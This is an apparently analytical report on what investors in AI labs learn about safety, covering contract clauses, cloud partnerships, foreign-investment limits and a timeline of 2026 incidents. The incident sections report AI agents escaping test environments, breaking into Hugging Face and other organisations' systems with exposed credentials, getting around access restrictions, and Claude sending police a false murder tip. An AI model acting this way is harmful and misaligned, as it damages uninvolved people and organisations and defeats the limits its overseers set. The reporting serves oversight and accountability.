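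Every stockholder is entitled to this statement, however small their holding. If a lab's stated benefit is the safe development of AI, the statement should cover safety. However, the board chooses the standards, the law does not require an outside check, and the contents may be two years out of date. OpenAI's main company became a public benefit corporation on 28 October 2025, so its first statement may not be due until October 2027, some months after its expected listing. An investor in the private round could ask to see the objectives and standards now. It would also be useful to learn that the board had not chosen any after a year.

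### Pooled vehicles and employees

In 2024 the venture firm Menlo Ventures gathered many smaller investors into a $750 million vehicle to buy more of Anthropic, and Thrive Capital set up a similar one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Under the model agreement, such a vehicle would probably count as a major investor. The confidentiality clause would allow Menlo to pass information to the vehicle's members, but the agreement would not require it to. The members would have only the rights in their own contract with Menlo.

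Some people who believe they have invested in a lab this way may own nothing. In a notice first published in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) warned that any sale of its stock without its board's approval "is void and will not be recognized on our books and records". It also said that it did not permit pooled vehicles to acquire its stock, but did not explain how this applied to existing ones such as Menlo's. Anthropic updated the notice on 12 May (The Defiant, *Anthropic Flags Unauthorized Tokenized Shares*). The May version named eight trading platforms, including the well-known Hiive and Forge. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) said that many people, and perhaps even institutions, might wrongly think they held Anthropic shares.

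According to the notice, buyers in unapproved sales "would have no stockholder rights", so they could not inspect records or claim a benefit statement. A buyer in an approved secondary sale may not get much more information. Under the model agreement, a seller can pass on its contractual rights only to an affiliate, a family member or someone who acquires a large enough block of shares.

Employees who own shares are usually below the major-investor threshold, and private companies often ask them to waive their rights under section 220 when they receive stock. However, a private company that relies on a federal exemption to issue more than $10 million of stock to its staff within a year must give them financial statements and a description of the investment's risks. Employees on the safety team may know far more about safety than any investor, but they learn it through their jobs, usually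 under a confidentiality agreement. A sales employee with the same shares may know no more about safety than the public does.

### Three events under the model text

Suppose each of the following happens on 1 July at a private lab that has signed the model agreement unchanged and whose financial year ends in December.

Suppose the lab finds that its newest model gives novices substantial help with a dangerous pathogen, a result that crosses a threshold in the lab's safety framework. The lab has no duty to tell a major investor, then or later. The accounts for the quarter, due by 14 November, would not reflect the result unless it had delayed a product and reduced sales. An investor who happened to ask could meet an officer, but the lab could withhold the test report as confidential and decline to write a summary. An observer would hear about the result if management took it to the board,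 but might have to leave the room for that part of the meeting.

In the second case, an intruder copies the AI model's weights, the files needed to run it. The model agreement has an optional cybersecurity clause that requires the lab to assess its risks, restrict access to its data and train its staff, but does not require it to tell investors about a breach. Laws on personal data might force the lab to notify the people affected, but weights are not personal data.

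A note in the annual accounts might mention the theft, because US accounting rules require companies to describe material losses that are at least reasonably possible. The lab would have until late June to deliver those accounts, almost a year after the break-in. Quarterly accounts need not contain all the notes. The lab could also withhold any privileged analysis of the theft.

In the third case, the head of safety testing resigns after objecting in writing to a release. Again, the lab does not have to tell anyone. A major investor who noticed the departure could ask an officer about it, but has no contractual right to speak to the former head of testing. The lab could treat the written objection as confidential, and as privileged if it was a request for legal advice.

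A clause on severance pay could alert an observer to the departure. Under one option in the model, the company needs its board's approval for any severance arrangement that may pay an individual more than $200,000. A settlement above that amount with the departing head would then appear in the board's papers, and an investor with an observer might learn how much it was before learning why the head left.

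### A safety reporting clause

The model agreement's optional anti-corruption clause offers a better pattern. It requires the company to "promptly notify" investors of enforcement actions and to answer their questions about compliance. A similar clause for safety might read, in plain words:

1. The company will notify the investor if a model crosses a danger threshold in its safety framework; if the company skips or postpones a test that the framework requires, or loosens the framework; if anyone obtains a model's weights without permission, or the company has good reason to suspect it; if a model causes serious harm or nearly does so; or if a senior member of the safety staff leaves within six months of objecting in writing to a release.

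2. The company will send a first notice within five working days of the day an officer learns of the event, and a fuller account within 30 days. After each quarter it will send a list of all such events or a signed statement that there were none.

3. Each notice will state what happened, when it happened, when staff first noticed, which models it affects and what the company has done about it, including whether it has released the model. The company may leave out details that would help someone repeat an attack or build a weapon, but must identify the subject of anything it leaves out.

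4. The company will send each notice to a named person at the investor. It will also let one outside expert, whom both sides accept, read the underlying records at its offices. It may withhold legal advice, but not the facts on which its lawyers advised.

The quarterly statement is important because without it, an investor who hears nothing cannot tell whether there were no accidents or the lab concealed one. The statement requires the lab to make a signed claim that could later prove false. The trigger for skipped tests stops the lab from avoiding bad news by not testing.

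Some gaps remain. The deadline runs only from when an officer learns of the event, so staff could protect the lab by telling officers late. The resignation trigger might lead managers to discourage written objections, and an employee who leaves quietly may not want investors to hear why. A lab with a vague safety framework would seldom cross a threshold. An investor could partly address this by having the framework added to the model's list of policies that need board approval, so that any material waiver would need board approval too.

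### Why a fund may not get the clause, or want it

A lab popular enough to ask investors for promises has little need to grant them unusual information rights, and can refuse. Altman once wrote to Brockman that OpenAI had "the leverage to ask for a soft promise" from new investors not to back competitors, and that only a few companies ever get to do so. The message is among the court exhibits in techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai*.

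A fund's size also limits what it can negotiate. Anthropic raised $65 billion in its May 2026 round, according to Gunderson Dettmer (2026), a law firm that worked on it. A fund offering $200 million would have supplied 0.3% of the money, and Anthropic could probably have replaced it easily. Granting the fund a safety clause would have encouraged other investors to ask for one, and each new recipient of the information would have made a leak more likely.

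Large investors acting together would be harder to replace. The law firm Gunderson Dettmer represented four lead investors in that round and several others, so it could have drafted a single clause for all of them. It is not public whether anyone asked for one.

Bargaining power also shifts. By December 2026 OpenAI had cut both the amount it hoped to raise and its valuation, which should have made it more willing to negotiate. But if it goes public in the first half of 2027, contractual reporting rights may last only a few months. An investor in that round might do better to use its bargaining power to get warranties, which can expose past failures before it pays.

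Some investors would turn the notice clause down even if a lab offered it. Suppose a fund is about to sell $500 million of its shares in the lab when it receives notice that a model has been stolen. Anti-fraud law may prevent it from selling to a buyer who does not know about the theft, and the confidentiality clause prevents it from telling any buyer who has not agreed to keep the secret. A fund without the notice clause can go ahead with the sale. A fund that receives bad news may also have to report a lower value for its stake to its own investors. If an accident follows, people will ask what the fund knew and why it did nothing, though a holder of 0.05% of a lab may have had little power to act.

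Investors who plan to sell soon therefore benefit most from not knowing. A pension fund that expects to own its shares for twenty years benefits less, because it will probably still be a shareholder when the accident happens.

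## What strategic investors see that financial investors do not

Strategic investors depend less on reporting clauses, because they also work with the lab. A cloud provider that runs a lab's models on its own computers may notice a break-in before any venture fund hears of it.

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is the fullest public account of these relationships. It was published by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law and can demand documents for a study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. In January 2024 the FTC sent compulsory orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked for the partnership agreements, the reasons behind them, the subjects of regular meetings and any rights to influence a partner's products or governance. The companies supplied material until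 September 2024, and the FTC published the report in January 2025.

Staff removed or blurred details to protect the companies' secrets, so many findings concern "at least one" unnamed partnership. A right that one cloud provider has at one lab may not exist at the other lab. The orders also included no questions about safety testing, so the fact that the findings contain little about it is only weak evidence that the partners never discussed it.

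### What the cloud providers obtained

At least one partnership let the cloud provider's executives advise the lab, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Providers reportedly used these rights to differing extents. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic reportedly carried no voting rights.

Several partnerships limited what the lab could offer other cloud companies. One in effect stopped the lab from releasing a new model on its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud. This sales term also has a side effect for safety, because a provider that must launch a model on the first day needs access to it before release.

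The providers also obtained a great deal of information that competitors could not get, including the models themselves, the methods for developing them, and the processes for testing and deploying them. One provider tracked its partner's revenue weekly, whereas major investors under the model venture contract receive quarterly accounts.

Only some of this information bears on safety. A provider with a copy of the model can run its own tests, and one that knows the lab's testing methods can spot what the lab didn't test. Advance notice of a release gives a provider time to object. The other information is technical, such as chip designs, training data and forecasts of computing needs, or commercial, such as customer numbers, prices and revenue. Even so, a provider that can see when a training run ends and when the model goes on sale could estimate how long the lab had for testing.

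### How a partner could learn about safety

Early access to a model is the most useful channel, because the provider can choose what to test. In a statement prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described its own safety review of OpenAI's models inside the products it planned to sell. It tried to make its chatbot misbehave and measured how often the chatbot produced harmful or unsupported answers. Those failures would embarrass a software company. Testing whether a model helps novices make a pathogen takes biologists and months of work, so a provider may prefer to rely on the lab for that.

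Joint engineering lets employees of the two companies talk to each other. In at least one partnership, employees could join teams at the other company and spend most of their time there. One company told the FTC that these employees were "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. An engineer who sits with a lab's staff may hear which results worried them and who wanted a delay, information that an investor's contract is unlikely to provide. But the engineer is there to make the model run faster and has little reason to pass this on to whoever manages the investment.

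Hosting a lab's models gives a cloud provider evidence of how customers use them. All three cloud companies sell access to many labs' models, and the FTC staff found that at least one tracked which models its customers used. Microsoft also runs customers' requests and the models' answers through filters for harmful content. Counts from those filters could show whether attempts at misuse were rising and how often the model complied. The counts would cover only Microsoft's customers, not people who use a lab's chatbot directly. Usage logs would also miss an incident inside the lab before release.

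A board seat lets an investor see what management tells the directors. Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for more than three years, until 2023. Microsoft received very little notice when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023. It later had an observer on the board, but gave up that seat in July 2024 under scrutiny from competition authorities. A spokesperson said that Microsoft would keep receiving information, and that regular meetings with stakeholders would help with "stronger collaboration across safety and security". Such meetings are a poor substitute for a seat because management decides what to present and does not have to share the directors' papers.

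Competition authorities have good reason to dislike these channels. One company's documents mentioned the risk of cloud providers "cloning" their partners' research. An engineer who learns how a lab tests a model may also learn how to build one. A rule that limits these channels to protect competition can therefore leave the lab's best-informed investor knowing less about safety.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

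Microsoft and OpenAI also reviewed models through a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures Microsoft dated to 2021. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a further product. Their teams then documented the risks they had looked for, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. The documents covered attempts to break the model and, where the teams thought it appropriate, third-party evaluations. The review also examined what the model could do. Several models went through it, including OpenAI's GPT-4, which powered Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

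In principle, this is the best source of safety information any investor in a lab is known to have had. The documents would cover what the companies tested, what failed and which outside parties had done checks, and the board's decision would show what the companies released despite the failures.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, gave a less flattering account in a *New York Times* article that the NZ Herald reprinted that June. He said that in 2022 Microsoft quietly tested in India a new version of Bing that some OpenAI staff believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft ran the test without the safety board's approval. By his account, the board learned of it from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider launch.

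Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, told the newspaper that the India tests had not used any of OpenAI's models. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. The mention of a predecessor is odd because Microsoft had written eight months earlier that the joint board's procedures went back to 2021 and that it had used them for GPT-4.

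Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but later reporting supports it. Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2025) describes a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, according to which the India episode contributed to the OpenAI directors' loss of trust in Altman. The directors probably would not have cared about the test if it had involved none of OpenAI's technology.

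Financial investors in OpenAI who relied on Microsoft to keep watch were relying on a company that seems to have been less cautious than OpenAI. OpenAI had warned Microsoft against putting GPT-4 into Bing too soon, according to *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (Dixit, 2023), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Microsoft launched the chatbot in February 2023 and had to shorten its conversations when it behaved erratically. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney* criticised Microsoft for not revealing at first that it had tested the chatbot in India, or what it had learned there.

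OpenAI's own directors had trouble finding out what the safety board had decided. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that it had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the safety board's review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Jurors watched her deposition during Musk's lawsuit in 2026.

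A fund with a board observer at OpenAI would have heard what the directors heard. If the fund had asked in early 2023 whether the safety board had approved the additions, someone might have given it a wrong answer in good faith.

### What Microsoft kept after the restructuring

When OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025, Microsoft (2025) put its stake at about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, and said its rights to OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032. The rights covered the models' architecture and weights, which is enough to run a model and test it without OpenAI's help. Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods for up to five years. Those rights extended to models that OpenAI meant to use only internally, so Microsoft might be able to learn about a system that the public would never see.

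The announcement did not mention the Deployment Safety Board or any right to review or stop a release. It mentioned safety only once, when it said Microsoft's rights would extend to future models with artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely meaning AI that can do whatever people can), "with appropriate safety guardrails". It did not define that phrase.

A new panel of independent experts was to check any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. This would have been a rare outside check on what a lab says its models can do, though it served a commercial purpose, since confirming the claim would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's rights to research methods. On 27 February 2026 the companies said that the process "remains the same" (quoted in Willison, 2026), but two months later they agreed that the payments would run until 2030 whatever OpenAI's technology achieved.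 Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyses Microsoft for its customers, concluded that the AGI clause had gone.

Under the April terms, OpenAI's products still generally appear first on Microsoft's cloud, according to Microsoft (2026). Microsoft's licence to the models and products continues until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* reported that Microsoft kept its 27% stake. The April announcement does not mention the safety board. Companies list commercial terms in such announcements, so the board may still exist, but an investor should ask before counting on it.

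Two of the investors that the FTC studied have also moved to back a second lab. Amazon, already one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft now backs Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Both could therefore compare the two labs' safety practice from the inside, but their contracts may not allow it, since a lab is unlikely to let a partner use its secrets to judge a competitor.

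### Limits on foreign investors

Sovereign funds can invest as much money as a cloud provider and still learn far less. One reason is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government agencies that reviews foreign deals for national security risks. A 2018 law lets the committee review even a small foreign stake in a company that has critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It can do so when the investor gets access to material non-public technical information, a board or observer seat, or a say in certain important decisions.

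Under these rules, a lab can show test results to a foreign fund, but that access makes the investment reviewable. The committee can then impose conditions, and the president can block the deal. A fund that wants to invest quickly will often give up the access to avoid a review, and the model venture contract has an optional clause for this. Samsung and SK hynix, the South Korean chipmakers that invested in Anthropic, face the same choice even though they are strategic investors.

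The regulations define technical information fairly narrowly. It covers non-public knowledge of how critical infrastructure works and the information needed to design, develop, test or make a critical technology. It does not include financial information about a company's performance. So a lab could probably tell a Singaporean fund that a model had crossed a danger threshold, that someone had stolen its weights, or that the head of testing had objected to a release. A detailed method for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities would be much harder to share. But a lab that doesn't want to disclose anything can cite the rules as its reason, and few funds will want to argue about national security with a company they are trying to invest in.

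A foreign fund should therefore ask for dates, decisions and outcomes, and leave the methods to an expert who is allowed to see them.

### Four investors compared

The table shows what four investors in a private lab could expect to learn on fairly ordinary terms. The cloud provider hosts the lab's models and receives them early. The venture fund led a funding round and has an observer on the board. The sovereign fund has given up any right to technical information or a board seat. The last investor owns part of a pooled investment vehicle.

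| Question | Cloud provider | Lead venture fund | Sovereign fund | Pooled-vehicle holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the lab test? | Some methods, through joint work | Published documents and what officers explain | Published documents and perhaps a summary | Published documents |
| What failed? | What its own tests find, and more if there is a joint review | What management tells the board | What the lab chooses to say | What the lab publishes |
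| What did the lab release anyway? | Often known before release | Known if the board discusses it | Usually learned after release | Learned after release |
| What went wrong in use? | Failures on its own platform | Serious incidents, if the board hears of them | Incidents its contract makes the lab report, if any | News reports |
| Who objected? | Perhaps, through engineers | Departures, but seldom the reasons | News reports | News reports |
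| Who outside has checked? | Its own staff, and evaluators named in a joint review | Can ask, and can hire an expert | Can ask, but its expert may see less | Only evaluators the lab names publicly |

The cloud provider can answer every question better than the venture fund can, mainly because it works with the lab. If Microsoft had bought the same 27% of OpenAI but did no business with it, its knowledge would be much closer to the venture fund's. A chipmaker that sells to a lab through a cloud company may know little more than a venture fund does, although the chipmaker and the cloud company both count as strategic investors.

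### Whether the others can rely on the cloud provider

A smaller investor might reason that it does not need to see the lab's files because Google, Amazon or Microsoft has seen them and is still investing. This reasoning has some merit. Google had worked with Anthropic for years when it agreed to invest far more in April 2026. It employs people who can judge an AI model, and it had a lot to lose by backing a lab that was about to collapse. A cloud provider also puts its name on the models it sells, so a bad failure would affect its customers as well as its shares.

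The providers' own documents suggest they had other aims. The FTC staff found that one company listed a large commitment to buy cloud services first among its strategic reasons for its partnership. One provider noted that it could resell the computing equipment or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. Another called its partnerships a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. At least one company had said publicly that a separate team negotiated the cloud contract, but the documents indicated that several companies saw the investment and the computing sales as linked.

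A cloud provider's profit from selling computing to a lab can outweigh its interest in safety as a shareholder. In the earlier worked example, owners who kept their shares were $5 billion better off if the lab was careful. A provider with 15% of the lab would get $0.75 billion of that. But suppose a careless lab released its models sooner and so bought an extra $5 billion of computing from the provider. At a 30% profit, the provider would earn $1.5 billion on those sales, twice what it lost as a shareholder. A venture fund with the same 15% sells no computing, so it would still prefer the careful lab.

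Real contracts are large enough for this to matter. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, which was more than Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth at the time. The risk of harm to its reputation would give Microsoft an opposing incentive, but that did not stop it from releasing Bing's chatbot in 2023.

Cloud providers also compete with the labs they invest in. A provider that found a serious weakness in a lab's model might quietly check whether its own model had it too. If it then pressed the lab to fix the weakness, confidentiality would normally stop it from telling other shareholders, so they would not know whether it had forced a fix or ignored the problem.

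Outsiders also can't infer much from an informed investor keeping its shares, because the best-informed shareholder could be the least able to sell. It may need the lab's permission, and what it knows may make a sale illegal. A sale could still be illegal after the lab goes public, because rules on equal disclosure would not usually prevent the lab from sharing confidential information with a partner that had agreed to keep it secret.

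A cloud provider's new investment in a lab is better evidence about the lab than the provider's existing shares, because the provider could have kept the money. But it mostly shows that the provider expects the lab to grow and buy computing. A provider's refusal to host a new model on safety grounds would reveal more, since the provider would lose sales. Investors negotiating with a lab can ask whether any partner has ever delayed or refused a release for that reason, and whether any partner still has the power to. The answer contains no technical information, so the lab could also give it to a sovereign fund, and could put it in a warranty.

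## How long incidents take to reach investors

An investor who doesn't host a lab's models usually hears of a safety incident only when the lab, a victim or a journalist makes it public. Four dates show how long that took: when the incident happened, when the lab noticed, when someone told the affected parties or the authorities, and when it became public. Measuring the gaps between these dates separately helps distinguish a lab that took three months to notice a failure, which has a monitoring problem, from one that noticed within a day and chose to keep quiet for three months.

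### Building a timeline

Few incidents have four exact dates, so a timeline needs some rules. If a source gives only a month, the lag is a range. A missing date stays unknown, even if a guess seems safe. The public date is the first day an outsider could have connected the incident with the lab.

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed a break-in without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's investors had no reason to connect the first announcement with their company, so for them the incident became public on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began.

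The start date is also debatable. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) used other people's exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face. OpenAI said in its technical report that it had no evidence connecting this with the July break-in. If the two are treated as one incident, the count is 56 days instead of ten.

| Incident | Happened | Lab noticed | Affected parties or authorities told | Public | From start to public |
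|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of OpenAI's internal discussions | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | Law enforcement not told | July 2024 | More than 14 months |
| Claude enters one organisation's systems | January 2026 | August 2026 | By 9 September; exact date unknown | 9 September 2026 | 221 to 251 days |
| Claude enters three other organisations' systems | From April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July, but one not yet reached | 30 July 2026 | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
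| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 19 July; connection found 20 July | 20 July | 21 July 2026 | 10 days |
| Claude sends police a false tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October 2026 | 83 days |
| Claude acts against real people in a UK government test | By 28 July 2026; start unknown | 28 July, by the tester | Unknown | 4 August 2026 | At least 7 days |
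| Outsiders enter Anthropic's business systems | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | October 2026 | Unknown |

### When the lab had not noticed

In most of the 2026 cases, the longest delay came before anyone at the lab knew what had happened. The false police tip is the clearest example. Anthropic had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page, the model filled in a form and falsely claimed to have seen someone near the scene of an unsolved murder. The tip went to spam and never reached detectives.

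Anthropic took 72 days to discover that its AI model had made a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, another nine to tell the police and two more to make the incident public. The police gave the date of discovery in a statement and called the delay "unacceptable", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). They had not known about the tip until Anthropic told them.

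The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. Investors therefore can't check those dates with the affected organisations, as reporters could check with the police.

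Two earlier disclosures show how much disclosure depends on whether a lab searches for incidents. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. When it published, Anthropic had reached only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

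That search missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. It described the incident on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic had started the search because agents at its competitor OpenAI got outside their test in July. Without that accident, Anthropic's shareholders might not have learned of the failures from January and April.

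In the UK case, the first to notice was the tester, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. On 28 July, during a cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5, its security team saw unusual data transfers. A week later, on 4 August, AISI published its *Incident Report*, which disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's own study of the model's behaviour, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), came out on 23 October, so an investor who read only the lab's studies would have learned of the incident 80 days after AISI disclosed it.

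News of the intrusion into Anthropic's business systems also came from outsiders. Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had got in, and Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, 2026). In a case like this, the intruder knows before the lab does and can decide when to publish.

### When staff saw a warning and thought it minor

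OpenAI's ten-day lag was short compared with Anthropic's. But OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in, and staff did not consider them serious enough to stop the tests.

Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left each other notes, and found agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. A second alert followed on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal software service until it failed. Responders then found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, told the software's developer about the flaw on 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

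If the June alert counts as noticing, OpenAI noticed the problem two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also said that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered. A contract that requires notice once an officer learns of an incident would not have helped investors here, because the information did not reach the officers.

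According to both OpenAI and CTech, OpenAI did not know for about a week that its own agents were responsible for the break-in. The two accounts differ on when the company first communicated with Hugging Face about it. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. CTech, citing Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and three people familiar with the investigation, reported that the two companies did not communicate about the hack until around 20 July.

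None of the early warnings appeared in OpenAI's announcement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) or in the updates it added later that month. They became public with the technical report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covered on 26 August. Investors learned of the break-in after ten days, but waited another five weeks to learn that staff had seen warning signs. The second disclosure was more useful for judging OpenAI's safety practice, because any lab can suffer a novel attack by its own model, and how it responds to early warnings matters a great deal.

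### When the lab was investigating, or chose not to tell

The need to investigate is often a fair reason to delay disclosure. OpenAI's first announcement described one of the models involved as "pre-release", which suggested that a coming product had gone wrong. A week later the company explained that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. An investor who relied on the first announcement might have expected a product delay that was never likely.

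But a company can also use an ongoing investigation to explain almost any silence. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions the day before on the grounds that the company was still investigating. Hugging Face published a technical account before OpenAI did, and on 29 July Fortune (2026) cited Hugging Face's count of 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed. For about four weeks, OpenAI's investors could learn more about some parts of the incident from Hugging Face, the victim, than from OpenAI.

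A lab can also limit an investigation by choosing the dates it covers. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, examined the agents' behaviour for OpenAI. OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The May and June warnings fell outside that period.

The 2023 theft is the only case where the lab clearly knew about the incident and chose not to tell the public. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details from staff discussions about its technology. Executives told employees at a meeting in April 2023 and also told the board. They decided not to announce the theft publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed the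 hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and did not inform the FBI.

OpenAI's reasoning covered customers and national security but not investors. Yet a company whose value lies largely in its research loses something that matters to shareholders when a stranger reads its researchers' discussions. As a private company, OpenAI had no general duty to tell its shareholders.

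Some reporting duties have since appeared. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) reported in October 2026 that the White House was requiring AI companies to report security incidents. Statutory deadlines also now apply to some incidents. But a report to the government does not reach shareholders unless someone publishes it.

A delay can have several causes at once, and outsiders can't always separate them. Anthropic waited nine days between finding the false tip and telling the police. It may have been checking for similar cases, preparing to brief the White House, or in no hurry because it considered the tip harmless. It judged the real-world impact of all the cases in that report "minimal", which might explain both the slow response and the short report.

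### Whether any investor heard sooner

There is no public evidence that a lab in any of these cases told an outside investor before it told the public. OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's report of 30 July both describe whom the companies contacted, and neither mentions investors. That is weak evidence that the labs did not warn investors, because a lab that privately warned a large shareholder would not announce it, and the shareholder would normally have agreed to keep it confidential.

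OpenAI told its employees, including those who owned shares, about the theft of staff discussions in early 2023. In early 2024, venture funds bought shares from OpenAI's staff in a sale that valued the company at about $80 billion. The buyers may not have known about the theft. If they didn't, the sale was a small version of Akerlof's used-car market, in which sellers know more about what they are selling than buyers do, although this theft would probably not have changed the price much.

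All the dated Anthropic incidents in the table became public between the company's confidential filing on 1 June and its public filing on 26 October. People who waited for the listing could look up each incident and compare it with the account in the prospectus. OpenAI submitted its draft by 8 June, so the break-in happened too late to be included in that first version. OpenAI can amend the draft, but the public will not see how it describes the break-in until the company files publicly.

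When Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, Claude had already entered one organisation's systems in January and at least one other's in April, but Anthropic did not know. Its draft prospectus therefore could not have described these incidents. If an investor had asked whether a model had ever broken into a real company, Anthropic could have truthfully answered that it knew of no such case.

An investor can partly guard against this with a carefully worded warranty. A company's lawyers often prefer to promise only that something is true "to the company's knowledge", which would have left the May investors with no claim. A flat promise that no such incident has happened makes the lab bear the risk of incidents it has not found, and gives it a reason to search its records before signing. A lab with many eager investors would probably refuse to make that promise, but might agree to state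 how thoroughly it had looked.

The safety reporting clause set out earlier would require a lab to notify investors within five working days of an officer learning of an incident. If an officer learned of the Hugging Face connection on 20 July, the lab would have had until 27 July to notify investors, six days after the public announcement. For the three incidents that Anthropic found on 24 July, the deadline would have been a day after publication. Investors might have heard about the false tip four days before the public, if it counted as serious.

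Such a clause would have helped investors very little in 2026, because labs usually published within days of understanding what had happened. Earlier notice would have helped far more in 2023, when the delay was more than 14 months, but the clause would not have applied because it covers stolen model weights and the hacker took discussions. A better version would cover any theft of confidential research. It would also require the lab to search its test records at set intervals and report how much it had searched, since the longest delays in 2026 came before anyone knew there was something to report.

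### Why labs that look harder seem to have more incidents

Five of the table's seven rows concern Anthropic or its models. That count depends heavily on who searched and who published, so an investor can't conclude from it alone that Anthropic was the least careful lab.

Suppose two labs each have 20 incidents in a year. The first reviews most of its records, notices 16 incidents and publishes them all. The second reviews few of its records, notices four and publishes two. The first lab appears eight times as dangerous as the second, though they are equally dangerous and the second knows much less about its own models.

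Victims often can't correct the public record because they don't know an incident happened. Hugging Face caught the intruder itself, but the Philadelphia police and the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing. If Anthropic had not looked, those incidents might never have become public.

The published cases also appear to be a small part of the whole. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies in its Frontier Risk Report and wants labs to log them systematically. Axios reported that Meta disclosed after the Hugging Face attack that its models, too, had hacked real systems during testing. In September OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by AI models, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Google DeepMind and xAI do not appear in the table,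 but given METR's findings, that is no reason to think they had no incidents.

Comparing rates is better than comparing counts, if the lab publishes how much it searched. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. After finding the fourth, it widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That result is somewhat reassuring for investors, though it depends on Claude recognising misconduct by other versions of itself.

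In AISI's test, by contrast, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. AISI had deliberately left the internet open and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, whereas most of Anthropic's runs probably gave Claude no way to reach outside the test environment. The two rates are therefore little evidence of whether the model was getting worse. Even a rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the model was able to do in the test.

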